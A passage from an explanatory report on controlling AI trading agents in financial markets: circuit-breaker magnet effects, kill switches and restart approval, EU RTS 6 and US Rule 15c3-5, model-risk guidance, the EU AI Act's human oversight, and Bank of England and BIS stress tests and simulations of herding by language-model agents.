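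*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, tests for a magnet effect using second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached a trigger, sudden price jumps became more likely, but further falls did not, and ordinary volatility did not rise. Traders also demanded more liquidity while the supply stayed about the same. The link between jumps and distance from the trigger was absent in a comparison period before the rule existed. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) also report signs of a magnet effect in China and conclude that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information.

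This is reasonable evidence that some traders rushed, but it comes from two crashes in one week, under a new rule and in an already volatile market. BOFIT notes that the rule would have stopped trading 20 times during the previous summer, so the triggers were probably too close to ordinary price moves.

The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect in the US in March 2020. On March 11 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% without reaching the first trigger at 7%. After the four halts that month, it fell to lows of between 8% and 12.2% without reaching the second trigger at 13%. These lows suggest that the second trigger did not pull prices down, but they are little evidence about the first. On March 16 the index hit the first trigger one second after the opening, which left almost no time for traders to rush to sell before the halt. Jian and colleagues note that research on other markets is divided.

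A circuit breaker's design may matter more than whether a market has one. China's second trigger was only two percentage points beyond the first and closed the market for the day, while the second US trigger is six points beyond the first and stops trading for only 15 minutes. The US also had a bad experience with a narrow gap on October 27, 1997. Trading stopped after the Dow Jones index fell about 4.5%, and soon after it resumed, the fall reached about 7% and the market closed for the day.

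### Choosing the trigger

US regulators and exchanges have moved the triggers for market-wide trading halts back and forth for decades. The first triggers, introduced in 1988, were set in index points and equalled falls of about 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. After the halts of 1997, the exchanges raised the first trigger to 10%. In the Flash Crash of 2010, the Dow fell about 9% without triggering a halt, and the exchanges lowered the first trigger to 7%.

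A firm can compare the cost of a rule's false alarms with the losses the rule prevents. Suppose a sensitive rule causes one false alarm a week, each costing $20,000 in missed trades, and prevents a $10 million loss once every five years. Over those five years, the 260 false alarms cost $5.2 million, so the rule is worth having. If false alarms were twice as frequent, the rule would lose money. The firm can measure the cost of false alarms from its own records, but it has to guess the size and frequency of the prevented loss, and stress tests can inform those guesses. The calculation also leaves out the risk that staff who see a false alarm every week may start to override the alarms.

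### Halt or sell

A rule that only stops new orders is usually safer for the market than one that sells. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, halting agents limited the crashes, while automatic stop-losses made them far worse. But the halted agents had not borrowed money to buy their shares. At five times leverage, the typical level among the cryptocurrency agents described earlier, a 20% fall would wipe out the customer's stake while the agent was halted. The exchange would sell the position before then, so a halt would leave the exchange to decide when to sell.

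A sensible compromise is to cancel open orders, block anything that increases risk, and let a person or a simple program reduce the position slowly. The firm can also avoid the problem by limiting borrowing in advance. If a firm runs many agents with rules that do sell, it helps to give each client different settings, which reduced joint selling in Kohli's simulation.

### One firm or the whole market

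A firm can stop its own system within milliseconds, but it can't see whether other firms are selling for the same reason. A market-wide halt stops everyone, including investors who want to buy. Neither measure suits a fault in one language model that thousands of customers use. The natural response would be to stop only the agents that run on that model. Brokers would need to know which model each agent uses. This is easy if the customer picked it from the broker's menu, but much harder if the customer connected an outside agent. The Bank of England has discussed market-wide guardrails for faulty AI models, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

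### Who may restart

After a halt, exchanges reopen at a set time and use an auction to set the price. This works because the exchange isn't faulty and only needs buyers and sellers to return. A firm that has stopped its own system can't rely on a timed restart, because the fault may still be there. When Knight Capital tried to fix its router while still trading, it spread the fault to seven more servers.

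Someone who doesn't earn money from the system's trading should approve any restart. That person should first know what caused the stop, which orders are still open, and whether the firm's record of its positions matches the exchange's. The firm can then restart with much smaller limits and raise them gradually. For a retail agent, the owner may be the only person available, so the broker could at least require the owner to look at the losses before switching the agent back on.

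### Systems that are dangerous to stop

Stopping a trading system can be riskier than letting it run. Suppose a dealer has sold clients put options, which pay out if the share price falls, on 100,000 shares. To offset the risk, its program has sold 40,000 shares short. After a sharp fall, the options lose the dealer $70,000 for each further dollar the share drops, while the short position gains only $40,000. The program would normally sell another 30,000 shares short to cover the difference. If a kill switch has stopped it, the dealer loses a net $30,000 for each further dollar the share drops.

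Exempting hedges from the limits creates another problem, because the dealer's extra sales also push the price down, as portfolio insurers' hedging did in 1987. A faulty program could also label any order a hedge. The code that enforces the limits should therefore independently calculate whether an order reduces the firm's total risk, and still cap the size and speed of orders that do.

Switching off one faulty market maker protects its owner and barely affects a busy market. But if many market makers stop at the same volatility level, most of the buyers disappear at once. A market maker's controls can instead cut back its trading in steps, first by offering to trade fewer shares with a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, then by quoting only on the side that reduces its position. A full stop is still right when the program's prices are wrong, because other traders will take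 every bad price it offers.

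## What the rules require and what central banks are testing

The law already requires many of these controls. The most detailed list is in RTS 6, a 2017 EU regulation for investment firms that trade by algorithm. It applies whether the algorithm is a one-line rule or a neural network.

### What trading firms must do

Before a firm releases a new algorithm or a substantial update, it must test that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must run these tests away from live trading. When the algorithm goes live, the firm must cap the number and value of its orders, among other things.

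While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem appearing. The firm also needs limits on the price, size and number of orders, and a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. This requirement might have stopped Knight Capital's router early.

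Every year the firm must review all of this, and its risk managers write a validation report for senior management to approve. The review includes a stress test in which the firm's systems must withstand twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months.

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with limited or no human intervention. A firm's language-model agent fits that definition if it places its own orders. If a person must approve each order, the firm may be able to argue that RTS 6 doesn't apply, even if that person approves them all without reading them. Private investors generally fall outside the regulation, so checks on their agents have to come from their brokers.

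The main US counterpart is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke. A broker with access to an exchange must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, orders with implausible prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule doesn't require a stress test or mention a kill switch.

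### Testing capacity and testing judgement

A firm can meet both numerical targets in RTS 6 without learning anything about how its model makes decisions. If its busiest day in the past six months brought 5 million messages, it has to show that its systems can cope with 10 million. A capacity test would not detect the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which about 373 agents crashed a share price by sending one order each over four minutes, or roughly 1.6 orders per second.

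The US thresholds wouldn't help much either. They mainly stop customers and brokers from taking on more than they can pay for, and each of those agents was selling about $30,000 of shares that its customer already owned.

The duty in RTS 6 that concerns judgement is the general one to test for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading, but the regulation doesn't specify a scenario, a number of runs or a pass mark. A firm that replayed March 2020 once and a firm that ran 200 invented crashes with false headlines could both plausibly claim to have complied.

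| Duty | Where it comes from | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand twice the peak messages and trading volume | RTS 6 | Capacity |
| Block orders that are too large or badly priced | RTS 6, Rule 15c3-5 | Nothing about the model, but limits the damage it can do |
| Avoid unintended behaviour and disorderly trading | RTS 6 | Judgement, in scenarios the firm chooses |
| Have independent staff validate models | UK guidance for banks | Judgement, often on past data |
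| Let a person override or stop the system | EU AI Act | The person's powers, not the model's decisions |

### Model-risk guidance and the EU AI Act

Banks also have guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong, in lending as well as trading. Under the Bank of England's 2023 principles, known as SS1/23, a bank should keep a list of its models, rank them by risk, monitor them in use, and have people who did not build a model validate it. Breeden (2026) writes in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the principles apply to any kind of model, but that the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI. In October 2025 the Bank's supervisors discussed with chief risk officers how to apply the principles to AI, including how to validate models independently and monitor them continuously.

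The quality of validation depends on what the validator measures. Someone who checked only how well Tan's mortgage model ranked borrowers would have missed the jump in defaults.

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2 in April 2026. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, so it gives banks little direct help with language-model agents. Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's senior official for bank supervision, wants lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. That seems sensible for a tool that summarises research, but less so if firms could also label an agent low-risk because each of its trades is small.

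Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for a human in the loop. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can understand their limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Separate provisions require the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so a lender could comply with a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene.

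The EU AI Act classes assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not trading or lending to companies. The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027.

### Stress tests in rounds

A firm can carry out every one of these duties without finding out what happens when its competitors sell too. The Bank of England tests this with its system-wide exploratory scenario. About 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, took part in the first one, and the Bank published the results in November 2024.

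In the first round, each firm received a scenario of sharp market moves over ten days and reported what it would sell, what it would borrow and whom it would lend to. The Bank then added up the answers, estimated their effect on prices and on other firms, and sent a revised scenario. The firms responded again, knowing more about what the others were doing. The exercise showed that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make, which no test of a single firm could have shown.

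The feedback calculation from the portfolio insurance example gives an idea of how much two rounds can capture. Let x₀ be the first fall and κ, as before, the further fall that each 1% fall causes. If the last scenario contained a fall of xₙ, the next one should contain

xₙ₊₁ = x₀ + κxₙ.

| κ | First fall | After one round | After two rounds | Final fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 8% |
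| 0.8 | 4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 20% |

Two rounds show most of the fall when feedback is weak, but less than half of it when feedback is strong, which is when the authorities most need to know its size. With κ = 0.8, it takes 13 rounds to get within one percentage point of the final fall. Real firms don't respond in exact proportion to a fall, so these numbers are only a guide. But staff at 50 firms can't reasonably answer the same questions 13 times, whereas trading programs could answer them overnight.

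The current method relies on managers to say what their firm would do. A manager may not know what a language-model agent would do, and the agent's own prediction is poor evidence. In an exercise for AI traders, firms would need to run the actual system in each round and report its orders. The Bank has not announced such an exercise. Its second system-wide scenario, which began in December 2025, is about private equity and private credit.

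### Project Logos

*Project Logos* (2026) describes an agent-based simulation of AI investors that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, owned by central banks), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building together. Language models act as portfolio managers, and researchers compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to know how the language models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

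BIS's one-page outline, *Project Logos*, adds two aims that bring it closer to a stress test: examining whether the agents amplify a shock under stress, and trying out interventions. Breeden gave examples of such interventions in her June speech. Designers could build public policy objectives into the agents' goals, or authorities could add market-wide guardrails against faulty AI models.

One way to build public policy into an agent's goals would be to penalise it for selling when few buyers are left. But a customer whose agent holds back may get a worse price than one whose agent doesn't, so firms would have little reason to adopt the penalty unless their competitors had to adopt it too.

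BIS has not published any results. The project page, last updated on June 4, 2026, lists the work as ongoing, and BIS plans a proof of concept and a report.

The comparison with rule-based managers is useful, but how useful depends on which rules they follow. Risk rules mattered more than similar opinions in Kohli's simulation. If the rule-based managers in Logos had a volatility target and the language models didn't, the language models could look calmer just because they lacked that rule. Testing both groups with the same risk rules, and then with none, would separate the effect of the rules from the effect of using language models.

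Logos may also miss fast crashes. It studies how managers divide money between investments, and the crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation depended on how many orders arrived within a few minutes. A simulation in which managers adjust their portfolios once a day could not reproduce those crashes, even if its managers were realistic.

### The dispute over AI stress tests in the UK

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of UK MPs who oversee financial policy, accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It said the Bank of England and the FCA must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It also wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would put their services to financial firms under regulators' oversight.

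Breeden replied on April 1, rejecting the "wait and see" description and listing years of work, including the model-risk principles, regular surveys, the AI Consortium and meetings with firms. No AI or cloud company had been designated a critical third party by then, though she wrote that preparations were advancing.

Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable and described three pieces of work. The Bank was studying how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets. It was adding AI to tests of firms' cyber defences and operations. It was also working with other authorities on simulations of herding by AI trading agents.

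Only the simulations deal with the shock the committee described, and they are research that doesn't require any firm to run its own system through a scenario. A fall in the share prices of AI companies is a serious risk, but it can happen without any AI agent trading. So the Bank had a good answer to the charge of inactivity, but it did not promise the test the committee had asked for. It also said it would monitor adoption and act "when justified", which is fairly close to a wait-and-see approach.

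Waiting is reasonable because so few firms let AI trade on its own that a compulsory test in 2026 would have had little to examine. Hall told the same committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet and would usually raise any concern with the firms involved and then with regulators, as Commons reported. But designing a test takes time, and Breeden wrote in the letter that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly.

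By June her emphasis had shifted. She said it was unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for every agent action, and gave this as a reason for the authorities to keep asking whether technology-agnostic rules are enough. Nobody had designed those rules with autonomous agents in mind, she said, and more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be necessary. The April letter had also promised to keep the approach under review, but it mostly defended the existing framework, while the speech raised the possibility that the framework would need additions.

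### The latest positions

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system, published its latest *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on November 26. The committee says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. It also warns that shared technologies and providers are deepening the links between financial firms.

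The FPC still considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions to be limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The FPC wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. It also warned that agents could speed up withdrawals and market moves even when each one works as intended.

Business Quarter gives more detail from the October survey on how much authority firms' agents had.

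| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Nearly half of the firms therefore had agents that could act in some way. The figures cover every kind of task, so they don't conflict with the FPC's view that use in critical functions is limited. But they suggest that firms could extend agents' authority quickly, because many already have the technology.

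The FPC also discussed customers' own agents. Some financial firms have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, and it is unclear who should pay when an agent makes a harmful transaction. Firms will need to determine which system started a transaction, who it was acting for and what it had permission to do.

The same FPC report describes similar strategies adding to a market fall, though the example doesn't mention AI. Many hedge funds use borrowed money to make similar trades in government bonds. The Bank's market contacts suggested that some of these funds had cut their positions, which helped push French government bond prices down and yields up. The effect on other markets was limited.

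On June 10, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from many countries, opened a consultation on 12 practices to help individual firms adopt AI responsibly. A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* lists four on governance across the organisation, six on risks during development and use, and two on cyber risks and outside suppliers. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the governance practices should help a firm decide whether to adopt an AI technology and at what scale.

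The FSB published its final report on October 16 and kept the number of practices at 12, as Lai (2026) reported in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. The FSB had stated that the June draft was not an international standard. According to Orrick (2026), it also said that it had not designed the practices for the risks of frontier AI models, though some of them would help. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden still expects the practices to influence supervisors, and suggests that firms compare their arrangements with them and keep a central list of their AI systems. Such a list would make it easier to find every system that depends on the same supplier.

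The UK has taken a similar route. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and from programmes in which firms test AI with its support.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

The best argument for existing rules is that a bad order does the same damage whoever or whatever wrote it. Knight Capital and Citigroup suffered their losses without AI. A position limit outside the model would stop a bad order from a tired trader, old code or a language model. In its 2025 framework, the Bank of England accordingly expected firms' own risk management and existing supervision to help control AI, including agents, in core decisions.

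Rules written for a particular technology also go out of date. A law based on the language models of 2023 might have focused on inaccurate text and ignored agents that place orders. Firms disagree about what counts as an agent, so a rule that applied only to agents would encourage them to call their systems something else.

The Bank also points to support from industry, as many firms that responded to its 2022 discussion paper saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. This suggests that the rules don't prevent adoption, but it is weak evidence that they prevent harm, because the firms would bear the cost of stricter rules. At the Bank's later meetings, firms said that risk management would have to change as they deployed more complex AI.

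One argument for new rules is that most present duties apply to one firm at a time. In the simulated headline crash, each agent stayed within its position limit and sold shares its owner was entitled to sell, so a supervisor could have inspected every account without finding a breach. Someone has to work out what the systems would do together, and only an authority can require competing firms to hand over the information needed.

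A firm also may not control the model it has tested. RTS 6 requires a new test after a substantial update, which works well if the firm writes the update. But an outside supplier could change a language model without the firm knowing how the model's decisions will differ. The two versions of Llama 3 described earlier behaved very differently.

These arguments conflict less than they appear to, because a duty can be specific about behaviour and still be neutral about technology. For example, regulators could add a second part to the annual stress test in RTS 6. Each firm would run its trading systems through a common set of scenarios, such as a false headline, a missing price feed and a fast price fall with few buyers, and report what the systems tried to buy and sell. The same test would apply to a one-line stop-loss and a language-model agent, and the regulator could add up the reported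 orders across firms.

Such a test would cost firms money, and those with simple systems might learn little from it. Firms could also tune their systems to known scenarios, so regulators would have to keep some scenarios secret and change them every year. The test would still leave out private investors' agents unless brokers ran it on the models they offer to customers. A broker that offers only a few models could do this, but not one that lets customers connect any agent.
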